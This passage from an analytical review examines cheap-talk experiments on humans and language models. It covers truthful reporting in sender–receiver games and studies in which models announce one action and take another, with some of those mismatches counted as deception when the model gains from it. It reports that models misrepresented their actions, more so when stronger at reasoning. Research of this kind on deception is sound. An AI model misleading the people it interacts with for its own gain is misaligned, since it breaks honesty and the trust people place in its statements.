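Human senders also reveal more than equilibrium allows. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (working paper 2003, journal article 2006), Cai and Wang had people play a version of the game with five states: 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9 and tried to match the state, while the sender wanted the receiver to choose the state plus d. Full honesty was an equilibrium when d was 0.5, but babbling was the only equilibrium when d was 4.

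In the babbling case, the message "5" should carry no information about the state, so each of the five states should occur in 20% of the rounds where "5" is sent. The state was 1 in 44% of those rounds and 5 in 29%, and it averaged 3.25 instead of 5. A sender who sees 1 wants an action of 5, so many of the senders who sent "5" were apparently adding their bias to the state, as the language models do, while those who saw 5 were telling the truth.

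Less information passed between the players as their interests diverged, and average payoffs were close to those of the finest equilibrium. Someone who looked only at the payoffs might have wrongly concluded that people were playing that equilibrium. Cai and Wang could assign about three quarters of their subjects to a type, such as senders who tell the truth, senders who name the action they want, receivers who believe the message, and receivers who subtract the bias. When mismatched types played each other, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Subjects showed no clear learning in one session of 31 rounds.

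This mixture makes human messages ambiguous, because a receiver who hears "5" doesn't know which type of sender he faces. A language model that follows one rule in nearly every round is much easier to decode, so its high information score doesn't mean it is more honest than people.

Two decades of later experiments have produced similar results. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* finds little or no support in this literature for the partition that theory predicts, and describes senders who instead add an amount to the state. Minozzi and Woon (2018), in *Direct Response and the Strategy Method in an Experimental Cheap Talk Game*, explain why this is unstable. Adding the bias is the best reply to a receiver who takes the number literally. Once receivers subtract the bias, senders do better by adding twice as much, receivers then subtract more, and so on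 until the messages reach the end of the scale and carry no information.

Minozzi and Woon suspected that senders exaggerate because they don't think through how the receiver will respond. They had some subjects write a plan for every state before the round began, expecting this to bring play closer to equilibrium. The plans had the opposite effect. Senders became more naive, and receivers' actions landed closer to the state, by about 6 points at the lower bias and 12 at the higher one, on a scale from −100 to 100. Simplifying the game may work better. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) replicated the excess communication with five states and found that the same people came closer to equilibrium with three.

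Language models may resemble people because they learn from human text, which contains many advisers who ask for a little more than they need. The habit could come from that text as easily as from a calculation about the receiver.

### When the equilibrium is a bad choice

Whether interval messages were worth using depends on the receiver, so their absence doesn't by itself show that the models can't reason about the game. The table gives average losses at b = 0.04, so smaller numbers are better. The first row is a calculation, and the rest follow from the formulas in *Truthful AI Advisors*.

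| Message | Receiver | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State plus 0.04 | Takes the number literally | About 0 | About 0.0016 |
| State plus 0.04 | Has learned to subtract 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0 |
| Exact state | Has learned that it is true | 0.0016 | 0 |
| One of four intervals | Chooses the midpoint | 0.0148 | 0.0132 |
| Babbling | Always chooses 0.5 | 0.0849 | 0.0833 |

In every row but the first, the receiver's action is right on average given what he hears. Whenever that holds, the sender's loss equals the receiver's loss plus b², so anything that makes his action less accurate raises both losses by the same amount. Her loss with the four intervals is nine times her loss with the truth.

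The benchmark's decoder is a receiver of this calibrated kind. The team fitted it separately to each model's messages in each condition, so it would correct for any regular exaggeration. Whatever messages the sender used, its average loss would be at least b², and revealing the state achieves that minimum. The team therefore calls equilibrium play a "payoff trap" against such a receiver.

Honesty still isn't an equilibrium. In equilibrium, the sender can't gain by changing her message while the receiver's reading of each message stays fixed. If he always subtracts 0.04, she gains by adding 0.08. The decoder's reading doesn't stay fixed, because it learns whatever rule she uses.

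None of this was in the prompts, which don't specify how the receiver interprets messages or whether he knows about the bias. If a model assumed that the receiver would take messages literally, ω + b was the right message to send. So the absence of partitions isn't evidence of poor reasoning, nor is near-full revelation evidence that the models had worked out what a calibrated receiver would do. The paper acknowledges that it leaves open what these models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

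The team also asked the models, outside the game, which action each player would like best for a given state and bias. Reasoning models answered correctly in 41 of 45 cases and the others in 39 of 60, with Llama making most of the errors. Answering only requires reading ω and ω + b off the payoff formulas, so these questions test whether a model understood what the players want, not whether it considered what the receiver would infer.

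### Telling the models how many intervals to use

In one follow-up test, the team told each model the correct number of intervals for its bias. The paper describes this hint in one place as only the number, and in another as the number plus the fact that equilibrium divides the scale into ordered intervals. The models still had to find the boundaries, and the team counted a message as correct if it named an equilibrium interval that contained the state.

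The other test checks whether models were merely obeying the hint. The team told them a number of intervals two higher than the correct one, and no equilibrium has that many. At b = 0.04, for example, the team told the models "six" instead of "four", and the formula for six intervals gives a negative first length (−0.23). The right-hand column of the table shows how often a model ignored the instruction and named an interval from the true partition. The ranges cover the four positive biases.

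| Model | Correct interval, given the right number | True interval, given an impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four other models | 0% | 0% |

The results with the right number of intervals rule out guesswork. The obvious guess for four intervals is equal quarters, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. At b = 0.04, the boundaries estimated from GPT-5.5's messages were 0.1803 and 0.5118, close to the equilibrium values of 0.18 and 0.51. The third equilibrium boundary, at 0.01, did not show up because only about two of the 200 states lay below it. Written working seems to matter a great deal, since the four non-reasoning models never named a correct interval. But the difficulty of the arithmetic doesn't explain everything, because Kimi-K3 was right in 41%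 to 45% of messages with seven or four intervals and in only about 20% with three or two.

The team first drew the wrong conclusion from these messages because their decoder misread them. In ordinary play nearly every message was a bare number, so the decoder they had registered in advance looked for a number and estimated the state from it. When a message contained none, it fell back on a *sentence embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The decoder worked for "0.54" but not for messages that named an interval, so the analysis put the models in the wrong categories. The pipeline's own checks did not reveal the fault. The team found it by scoring the text of the messages directly, without a fitted program. With a corrected decoder, the four reasoning models scored 0.52 to 0.57 at b = 0.01, close to the equilibrium's 0.53.

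A decoder that used only embeddings would have distorted the results even more. Embeddings don't preserve the value of a number written as text, so when the team tried such a decoder, near-full revelation looked like near-babbling. An experimenter who relied on it might have concluded that the models were playing the best-known equilibrium in the literature, when they were revealing the state almost completely.

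The program that counted intervals also had a fault. It added a penalty of 5.3 for each additional interval, but adding intervals could reduce the total squared error by only about 17. It could therefore never report more than two intervals, even for a simulated sender who used all seven perfectly. The team corrected this too, and now requires any such program to recover the right count from a perfect sender before anyone relies on its counts for a model.

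The two strongest models responded differently to the impossible number. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named a true interval in 9% of messages at b = 0.01, 14% at 0.04, 35% at 0.08 and 29% at 0.12. It evidently checked the instruction, at least sometimes, against something it had recalled or worked out, and did so more often where the true partition was simple. GPT-5.5 instead sent bare labels such as "Interval 9", which were consistent with the number in the instruction.

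GPT-5.5 may have noticed the contradiction and complied anyway, since the prompt allowed one message and no explanation, which left no way to report the problem. Reasoning models deliberated two to three times longer over the impossible number than over a possible one, which suggests that something about it gave them difficulty. Some runs never finished, and the team has only 89 of the planned 200 messages from GPT-5.5 at b = 0.12 and 88 from Kimi-K3 at b = 0.04. The missing messages probably don't matter much, because these models' rates are so close to zero.

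### Deriving the partition or looking it up

Neither test separates a language model that derives the boundaries from one that remembers the formula, and *Truthful AI Advisors* concedes this. The formula has been in print for decades, and the Crawford–Sobel model is ordinary teaching material. MIT OpenCourseWare, for example, publishes the transcript of a lecture built around it. The hint gives the formula for ℓ₁ and the rule that each interval is 4b longer than the last, so the language model only has to substitute values. A language model that works out the indifference condition gets the same boundaries, so a correct interval is only weak evidence for either recall or reasoning.

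The correct answers rule out the crudest kind of recall. In what Cai and Wang call the canonical example, the bias is 1/8 and the finest equilibrium has two intervals that meet at 0.25. The benchmark's largest bias, 0.12, is close to this, but its boundary is at 0.26. A model that had memorised only the worked example could not have given the seven intervals at b = 0.01, so the reasoning models were at least applying a rule to new numbers.

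Asking for an impossible number of intervals doesn't help to distinguish a remembered rule from a derived one either. A model that substitutes six intervals into the published formula gets a negative length, from which it can tell that something is wrong. It can then try five, which also fails, and four, which works. Or it can recall the published formula for the maximum number. Gemini's refusals to comply therefore show that it checked the instruction, but not whether it remembered or derived the rule it used.

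An omission from the prompts suggests that models recognise the game. The partition depends on how likely each state is, but none of the three prompts printed in the paper includes the assumption that all states are equally likely. If the prompt with the hint also omits it, a model that gives 0.18 and 0.51 must have added the assumption itself, most likely from the textbook game, whose symbols appear throughout the prompt. A model that relied only on the description would have had to answer that the boundaries were undetermined, or assume equal chances by default.

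### Variants that break the formula

A sharper test would change the game so that the familiar formula gives the wrong boundary. The next table gives calculated figures for variants of this kind with b = 0.12. The textbook game has two intervals at that value, and two is still the maximum in each variant.

| Version | Boundary in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Textbook game | 0.26 |
| The sender wants the action 0.12 too low instead of too high | 0.74 |
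| The state is the lower of two random draws | 0.11 |
| The sender minds actions below her ideal four times as much | 0.09 |

Reversing the bias is the easiest change. It only mirrors the partition, so the longest interval moves to the bottom. A model that repeats "the intervals grow" will get this wrong, but a little thought is enough to get it right.

The lower of two random draws is a non-uniform prior, under which low states are likelier than high ones. The payoffs as functions of ω and a don't change, but the receiver no longer chooses midpoints. If the boundary is at t, his best action is (1 + 2t)/3 after hearing "upper interval" and t(3 − 2t)/(6 − 3t) after "lower interval". The sender at the boundary must still find her ideal action, t + b, halfway between the two, which leads to

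t² − 3(1 − b)t + 1 − 6b = 0

For b = 0.12, the solution on the scale is t ≈ 0.11. A test needs a single right answer, and this prior provides one. Szalay (2012), in *Strategic information transmission and stochastic orders*, shows for a class of payoffs that there is only one equilibrium for each number of receiver actions if the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is here.

The last row changes the payoffs. States are equally likely again, but the sender's squared loss counts four times when the action falls short of her ideal. The boundary t is now the state at which the higher action is twice as far from her ideal as the lower one. With the actions at the midpoints t/2 and (1 + t)/2, this gives t = (1 − 6b)/3, or about 0.09. One extra sentence in the prompt can state the change, and a model that overlooks it will answer 0.26.

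Published research includes other variants, though their solutions may also be in a model's training data. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018), the sender has to pay for her information. If the cost takes a particular form and is high enough, every equilibrium has intervals that shrink towards the top of the scale, the reverse of the usual pattern. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) gives the receiver some information of his own and finds that this can make the sender's messages less informative. Far fewer documents discuss these results than the original, so they are useful for checking whether a model gives the more famous answer instead.

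All of these variants ask for an equilibrium. The experimenter can instead state how the receiver behaves, as in the coin game, and Minozzi and Woon's game suggests a simple form. Their senders could say only "high" or "low", which removes the option of adding the bias to the state. If the receiver chooses a_L after "low" and a_H after "high", the sender's best cut-off between the two words is

c = (a_L + a_H)/2 − b

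Suppose the textbook game has this restriction, b is 0.12, and the prompt says that the receiver chooses 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". A model that reasons about this receiver will switch from "low" to "high" at 0.38, which is the best cut-off. A model that recites the equilibrium will switch at 0.26, and one that describes the state plainly will switch at 0.50. If the state is 0.30, the reciting model will therefore send "high" when "low" is the best message. If it is 0.45, the model that describes the state plainly will send "low" when "high" is best. With states on both sides of 0.38, a few dozen messages would locate a model's cut-off well enough to tell which of the three strategies it is using. The experimenter can then change the receiver's two actions and check whether the model's cut-off changes accordingly.

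## Announcing one action and taking another: two-by-two games with messages

An adviser has private information about her client. When a sender instead announces her own next action, an experimenter can check the announcement just by comparing it with what she then does.

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, a preregistered study, Taylor and Bergen (2025) compared the actions that 18 language models announced with the actions they took. Each model played two-by-two games, in which two players each choose between two actions, and could first write the other player a message in its own words. The prompts gave the payoffs without naming the game and called the actions A and B. Because the order in which a prompt presents its options can affect a model's choice, the study used 48 orderings of the text. Each condition had 144 trials, enough for three per ordering.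 The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results describe past generations.

Taylor and Bergen report that all the models misrepresented their actions in at least some conditions, and generally did so more often when it could benefit them. Models that were better at reasoning tended to misrepresent their actions more often.

### What a mismatch measures

The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. If the sender announces A and her opponent believes her, he will play A if he wants a match and B if he doesn't. She wins by playing B in either case. Her incentives are the same as in the opposed coin game, except that her message is about her own intention instead of the coin, so she should break her word if he is more likely than not to believe her.

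A mismatch between message and action isn't necessarily deception. If a sender says "A" with probability x and independently plays A with probability y, her mismatch rate is

x(1 − y) + y(1 − x)

If a player chooses her message or her action by tossing a coin, the two differ 50% of the time, although her messages carry no information and mislead nobody. The same happens in the babbling equilibrium of Matching Pennies, where both players choose at random. If she announces A nine times in ten and independently plays A nine times in ten, her message and action differ only 18% of the time, so she looks fairly honest even though the two are unconnected.

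A sender whose action doesn't match her message may have changed her mind or forgotten what she said. The mismatch counts as deception only if she stands to gain from the other player's false belief. The rate of mismatches in one condition can't establish that, so the informative results are changes in the rate between conditions that differ in what she could gain.

### Changing the payoffs

In one manipulation, Taylor and Bergen replaced Matching Pennies with Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and hunting the stag alone brings 0. A sender who is believed does best by announcing the stag and then hunting it, so she has no reason to mislead.

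This depends on the exact payoffs. If a hare were worth 3.5 to a hunter whose partner had gone after the stag, a sender who had decided to play safe would gain a little by announcing the stag. She would still do better, at 4, if both hunted the stag. But if she doubted that her partner would believe her, announcing the stag and hunting the hare would be sensible. Some mismatches between message and action in a Stag Hunt can therefore come from careful reasoning about the receiver.

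In another manipulation, every payoff was zero. A model gains nothing from either deception or honesty in this game, so continuing to mislead is not a mistake. If mismatches between announcement and action become less frequent, this suggests that the model is honest by default and misleads only for a reason. If they don't, the model may have a habit of misleading, or it may be choosing at random because nothing is at stake.

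The evidence from Stag Hunt is hard to assess because the paper reports an effect for four models in its results but for one in its discussion. The difference matters because, if 18 models were each tested at the usual 5% threshold with no correction for the number of tests, about one would show an effect by chance, but four or more would do so only about 1% of the time.

A model that responds to this change may still be relying on memory. Taylor and Bergen removed the names of the games, but both tables are classics, and A and B are standard labels for the actions. A model may recognise the table in which one player's gain is the other's loss as Matching Pennies, and recall that a player should keep her opponent guessing. It may recognise the other as a coordination game and recall that honest talk helps there. The 48 orderings guard against a score that depends on one lucky arrangement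 of the text, but they don't prevent this kind of recall, because they leave the payoffs and labels unchanged.

### When the other player has already moved

The most useful way to separate reasoning from recall is to change the order of play and keep the payoffs the same. If the other player moves first, the sender's message can't influence his choice, so a sender who misled him to change that choice no longer has a reason to mislead him.

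The next table compares three simple senders. The first works out how the receiver will respond and is honest when she has nothing to gain by lying. The second recognises the payoff table and follows the advice she remembers for that game. The third misleads out of habit.

| Condition | Reasons about the receiver | Follows a rule tied to the table | Misleads out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies, message before either player moves | Misleads if she expects belief | Misleads | Misleads |
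| Stag Hunt | Tells the truth | Tells the truth | Misleads |
| All payoffs zero | Tells the truth | No rule applies | Misleads |
| Matching Pennies, other player moves first | Tells the truth | Misleads | Misleads |

A remembered rule about the payoff table could therefore produce the difference between Matching Pennies and Stag Hunt, but not a difference between the two orders of play, since the table is the same in both. To respond to the order, a model has to consider whether its message can still affect the other player's decision.

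That is less than second-order reasoning. The model only needs to recognise that the receiver can no longer respond, not predict how he would have interpreted the message or what he believes about the model's incentives. It might also have learned a broader rule, perhaps from the many texts about card games, that there is no point in bluffing somebody who has already decided. But that rule is about how messages work, and a model that applies it correctly to the payoff table of an unnamed game has done some of what an economist does when she checks whether a theorem's condition holds.

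The first sender's truthfulness in the last row is an added assumption. When the message has no effect, the payoffs don't favour either message, so a model that reasons perfectly might still mislead. A drop in mismatches is therefore evidence that a model considered the receiver, but a steady rate doesn't show that it failed to.

A small reward for honesty would fix this. Suppose winning is worth 1, an accurate announcement earns the sender an extra 0.1, and the other player believes announcements eight times in ten. If the sender speaks before the other player moves, she earns 0.8 on average by misleading him and 0.3 by keeping her word. If he has already moved and she doesn't know what he chose, her announcement can't change her chance of winning, so she should announce her action accurately to earn the 0.1. Each order of play then has one right answer. The message is no longer strictly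 cheap talk, but the bonus is too small to change her choice when the message can influence him.

### Better reasoners and better memories

Taylor and Bergen also compared the models' behaviour in the games with their scores on separate reasoning tests, and found that models with higher scores tended to deceive more. Reasoning could explain this, but so could recall, because models that do well on such tests are often larger and trained on more text, and so may also remember more game theory. Both explanations predict the correlation for Matching Pennies.

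A correlation between reasoning scores and the effect of turn order would be more informative, because a rule tied to the payoff table can't produce that effect. The paper describes its turn-order correlation as significant but reports a p-value of 0.12. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in eight. The p-value may be a misprint, but as printed it doesn't support the claim. Eighteen models are also a small sample for a correlation, and models from the same developer share data and methods, so they aren't fully independent.

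A correlation across models also cannot establish how any one of them chose its message. With 144 trials per condition, if a single model's mismatch rate is near 50%, it has to change by about 12 percentage points before the study can distinguish the change from chance. The study could therefore miss the effect of turn order on a model that responded to it in one trial in twenty.

### Promises that the experimenter made

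In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the mismatch measure to larger groups, but they assigned the announcements instead of letting the models choose them. A model read the rules of a game for three, four or five players, a line stating what it had publicly announced, and a summary of the others' announcements. The prompt told it to maximise its own payout, and it then chose its real action.

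The researchers did this so that every model would have the same opportunities to break its word. But because the models don't choose their messages, the study can't show whether they reason about the receiver when choosing one. It can test how a model acts after an announcement, including how it responds to the announcements of others.

There were six games, all well known.

| Game | Choice | Payoff rule |
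|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteering pays 0. Not volunteering pays 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 if nobody does. |
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | The expensive dish gives more enjoyment, and everyone splits the bill. |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise. Staying pays 0. |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Each player keeps the catch unless the group averages more than 3 each, in which case all get 0. |
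| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | The pool grows by half, and everyone shares it equally. |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | Each player earns 3 times the lowest effort, less 2 times their own. |

Shi and colleagues covered every possible combination of announcements, treating combinations as the same if they differed only in which of the other players said what. They gave each of nine models 756 such scenarios, five times each, and took the model's most frequent answer to each scenario as its choice.

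The team sorted deviations by how they affected the player and the group, assuming everyone else kept their word. A *win-win* deviation raises the player's payoff without hurting the group. A *selfish* one raises it but hurts the group. An *altruistic* deviation helps the group but not the player, and a *sabotaging* one helps neither. Each game has its own measure of the group's welfare, such as the size of the diners' bill or whether the lake survives.

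On average, the models departed from the assigned announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. When a given type of deviation was available, they made it 73% of the time for win-win deviations, 38% for selfish ones, 28% for altruistic ones and 19% for sabotage. Group size made little difference.

### How often would an indifferent player break its word?

The average of 56.6% is lower than the 67% expected from a player that ignored its own announcement. The scenarios pair every announcement the model could have made equally often with each set of announcements by the others. Such a player's action would therefore differ from its assigned announcement half the time in a game with two actions and five times in six, or 83%, in a game with six. The 67% is the average over three games of each kind.

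GPT-5-mini scored exactly 67%, with 50% in each two-action game and 83% in each of the others. The next table compares it with three other models in four of the games, pooling the three group sizes.

| | Diner's Dilemma | El Farol Bar | Public Goods | Weakest Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Takes no notice of its announcement* | 50% | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38% | 96% | 47% | 50% |
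| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 58% | 37% | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | 33% | 83% | 0% | 4% |

The breakdown by type shows a pattern in GPT-5-mini's choices. In Diner's Dilemma it always picked the expensive dish, which gives a higher payoff whatever the others order. In Weakest Link, whenever its assigned effort differed from the lowest effort the others had announced, it switched to an effort with a higher payoff. It seems to have treated its own announcement as irrelevant and pursued the payoff, as the prompt instructed.

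Llama-3.3-70B deviated from its announcements a little more often than GPT-5-mini in Diner's Dilemma, but mostly in the other direction, by announcing the expensive dish and then choosing the cheap one. It chose the cheap dish in 21 of 24 scenarios, including every one in which it had announced the expensive dish, although the expensive dish was worth at least $3 more to it. An experimenter who looked only at the deviation rates might have thought the two models played similarly, but GPT-5-mini nearly always defected and Llama-3.3-70B nearly always cooperated.

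The strangest pattern in the data is Claude Sonnet 4.5's play in El Farol Bar, where it did the opposite of what it had announced in 23 of 24 scenarios. If the other players kept their word, about half of these reversals raised its payoff and half lowered it. Perhaps it expected them to break their word, but that alone wouldn't justify the pattern. Going is worthwhile if the chance of an uncrowded bar is above one third. So, given the same announcements from the others, it would make sense for Claude both to stay home after saying it would go and to go after saying it would stay home only if the bar was more likely to be crowded when Claude had said it would go. But players who believed Claude was going would have had more reason to stay away.

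A simpler explanation is the prompt's wording. After telling the model what it had announced, the prompt asked for its "actual action", which might suggest that the action should differ from the announcement. Qwen3-30B also reversed itself in most El Farol scenarios but never departed from its announcement in Public Goods, so the wording can't have had the same effect in every game. Testing this explanation would require a second version of the prompt, but the experiment has only one.

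We can also infer less about motive from the four types of deviation than their names imply. All of GPT-5-mini's deviations in Public Goods were selfish and all of those in Weakest Link were win-win, but a model that always chose the action with the higher payoff for itself would produce both results. In Public Goods, a deviation that raises the model's own payoff always hurts the group, while in Weakest Link the deviation that raises it most never does. To allow for this, Shi and colleagues calculate each rate only over scenarios in which that type of deviation was possible. This makes the games easier to compare but doesn't show whether a model considered the group at all.

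### One story for each game

Each of the six games has one set of rules, one story and one set of payoffs. The players are fishermen sharing a lake or diners splitting a bill, as in textbooks, and the rules of El Farol Bar name the bar. The study covers every combination of announcements, but with only one version of each game, it can't distinguish a model that worked out its choice from one that recognised the game.

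This matters most in Public Goods and Diner's Dilemma, where a single action is best whatever the others do. Each token contributed to the pool returns only 0.3 to 0.5 tokens to its owner, depending on group size, so a selfish player contributes nothing. The same answer appears in any introduction to free-riding. If the experimenters multiplied the pool by 6 instead of 1.5, each contributed token would return more than one token to its owner, and a selfish player would contribute all five. A model that still contributed nothing would be giving the textbook answer to a game with different payoffs.

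Weakest Link and El Farol Bar are better evidence of reasoning because the best choice changes with the announcements. A model can't do well by always repeating one remembered action. It has to connect the announcements to the payoff rule, although in Weakest Link a remembered rule such as "match the lowest effort" would be enough.

Even so, the scoring favours players that trust announcements, because it calls a deviation profitable if it would benefit the player when everybody else does what they announced. But a player who intends to go to El Farol Bar wants the others to stay away, so has a reason to announce "go". An undecided player might do the same to keep the bar empty. A model that discounted such announcements and went anyway could be classed as sabotaging. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in Volunteer's Dilemma, where a player who withdraws an offer to volunteer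 may be betting that somebody else will volunteer.

To test the models' awareness of the broken promises, the team had GPT-5.1 grade the written reasoning behind 20,428 deviations. The scale ran from no mention of the announcement to strategic remarks about it, such as noting that others might deviate too. Most deviations by most of the models received low grades, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mainly optimising payoffs without reflecting on the promise. This is plausible for a model like GPT-5-mini, but the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, and a model has little reason to discuss a promise it didn't choose to make. The researchers also point out that the grades can't capture reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

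*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, had three models play six games over ten rounds and make their own announcements. The models wrote a private plan, then made a public announcement, then acted. If the plan already contains the action the model later takes, a mismatch between announcement and action can't be a change of mind. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of deviations were already in the plan. That rules out one innocent explanation for most of these mismatches, but a plan to say one thing and do another could still come from a remembered strategy.

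The follow-up also found that the same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly every one in another, so a mismatch rate from a single game is not a reliable measure of a model's general honesty. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk. When the two kinds played together, a payoff gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A player who reasons about the receiver should revise how she interprets announcements as she sees how the others act, and the lasting gap suggests that at least some of these models did little such revising.

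## Cheap talk under different cover stories and message vocabularies

The studies of announcements described each game in one way. Other researchers have presented the same payoffs through several stories, or restricted the players to numerical messages, and measured how much the models' choices changed.

### A score for consistency across stories

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, who define when two descriptions present the same game, also propose a *robustness score* for how similarly a model plays under them. Suppose a model cooperates with probability p under one story and q under another. The score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a choice between two actions, it is

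D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a choice that goes one way with probability x. D is 0 if the two rates are equal and 1 if the model always cooperates under one story and never under the other. The robustness score is

R = 1 − D

The paper uses natural logarithms and divides by log 2, which gives the same number. If an experimenter tossed a coin to pick the story and showed an observer only the model's choice, D is the fraction of a bit the observer would learn, on average, about which story was picked.

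In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated 0% of the time in the business story and 98.7% of the time in the friendly one. The average rate is 0.4935, which has an uncertainty of 0.9999 bits. H(0) is 0 and H(0.987) is 0.1001, and their average is 0.0500. D is therefore 0.9999 − 0.0500, or about 0.95, and R is about 0.05, so one choice would almost always reveal which story GPT-4 had read.

The team ran no models itself and took these rates from 2024 charts by Lorè and Heydari, so the scores are of historical interest. In the same game, GPT-3.5 scores 0.94, and LLaMa-2, which went from 3% to 91% cooperation, scores 0.32. Averaged over four games, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.95, LLaMa-2 about 0.62 and GPT-4 about 0.50. The paper reports higher averages because it shrinks every effect by 30% to check that its conclusion doesn't depend on errors in reading the charts.

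Two features of the score affect comparisons between studies. With more than two stories, the score uses the two between which the model's behaviour differs most, so adding a story can lower the score but never raise it. A shift of the same size also lowers the score more near the ends of the scale. A model that moves from 0% to 10% cooperation scores 0.95, while one that moves from 45% to 55% scores 0.99.

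A low score isn't always a fault. In the friendly story, the friends are looking for a compromise. A reader could reasonably take that as an additional goal, which would give them a reason to cooperate that isn't in the payoff table.

### Adding messages to the stories

Lore and Heydari, who made the 2024 charts, have since added messages to their games. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), they paired copies of four small models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, where the last number is the size in billions of parameters. Each pair played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. The instructions came in a neutral version and in five stories, about rival firms, environmental policy, friends, colleagues and nations. In one arm the players saw only the results of earlier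 rounds, and in the other each could also send a short sentence before every choice. Lore and Heydari ran 100 games for each combination of model, story and arm.

They tested whether talk makes play more stable. For each of the 24 combinations of model and story, they calculated the cooperation rate in every round with and without messages, fitted a smooth curve through the ten rates, and measured the typical distance between the rates and the curve. Messages significantly reduced this distance in 17 combinations and never significantly increased it. For Qwen in the business story, it fell from 0.41 to less than 0.01. Falcon and Gemma were already fairly steady without messages, and their distances fell much less.

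But the cooperation rate can stay the same while individual players keep changing their actions. If half the players alternate between cooperating and defecting and the other half do so in the opposite order, the rate is 50% in every round. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, therefore counted how often each player changed its action from one round to the next. They kept the four models and six descriptions and ran 19,200 ten-round matches across four games. These were the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt, Snowdrift, in which each player would rather leave the work to the other but both do worst if nobody does it, and Harmony, another name for Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff.

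Players switched moves from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, 71 became significantly more stable with messages and five became less stable. One of the 71 was Qwen playing the prisoner's dilemma as a colleague, for which the earlier measure had found no significant change.

### What the messages put an end to

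Most of this large average effect comes from two models. The table pools the six descriptions, and its first two columns of figures cover all four games. Action A is the cooperative choice in every game.

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Chose A with messages, prisoner's dilemma | Chose A with messages, Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 91% | 94% |
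| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | 76% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | 82% | 94% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 80% | 86% |

A player with a fixed probability of cooperating would switch at most half the time on average, so rates above 90% mean that Qwen and Granite were alternating. Without messages, 92% of Qwen players and 83% of Granite players changed their action after every round. They did this even in Harmony, where they could have earned 5 points a round by both choosing A every time. In most of the Harmony games where both players alternated perfectly, they switched together, earning 5 points each in one round and 0 in the next.

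Alternating is not a strategy for any of the four games. Lorè and colleagues point out that a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer would produce the same pattern, but they didn't test this by varying how the prompt presents earlier rounds. If that is the cause, the messages mostly interrupted a verbal habit, which can happen without the model reasoning about what the other player will do.

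The models were also told to reason step by step but to reply with a single letter, A or B, so they couldn't write out any working. The results describe how small models answer under that limit, and reasoning models might behave quite differently.

With messages, players chose A more often in every game and earned more. Because the experimenters never swapped the labels, A was always both the cooperative action and the first option listed, so this could reflect either successful coordination or a preference for A. Such a preference couldn't explain the alternation without messages, but it could explain some of the steadiness with them. In a single round, B earns more in the prisoner's dilemma and A earns more in Harmony, yet the share of A choices with messages differed between these games by only 4 to 12 points, depending on the model. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since cooperation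 can be sensible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known end, but a model whose choices didn't depend on the payoffs would produce similar figures. Running Harmony again with the labels swapped would show which explanation is right.

### Would any text do?

A message adds text to the prompt as well as information about the other player. To separate these effects, Lorè and colleagues took finished games in which the players had talked, 20 for each combination of model, game and story. At each decision, they replaced only the latest message and recorded the probability the model then gave each action. One replacement was a string of irrelevant facts beginning "The sky is blue. Grass is green."

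Because they didn't replay the games, they calculated expected switching, the chance that independent choices in two adjacent rounds would differ. They used the formula for a sender whose message and action are unconnected, replacing x and y with the probabilities of choosing A in the two rounds. The next table shows by how many percentage points each kind of text reduced expected switching compared with no message. Negative numbers mean that the text made play less stable.

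| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The player's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Irrelevant facts | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant facts, shown as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

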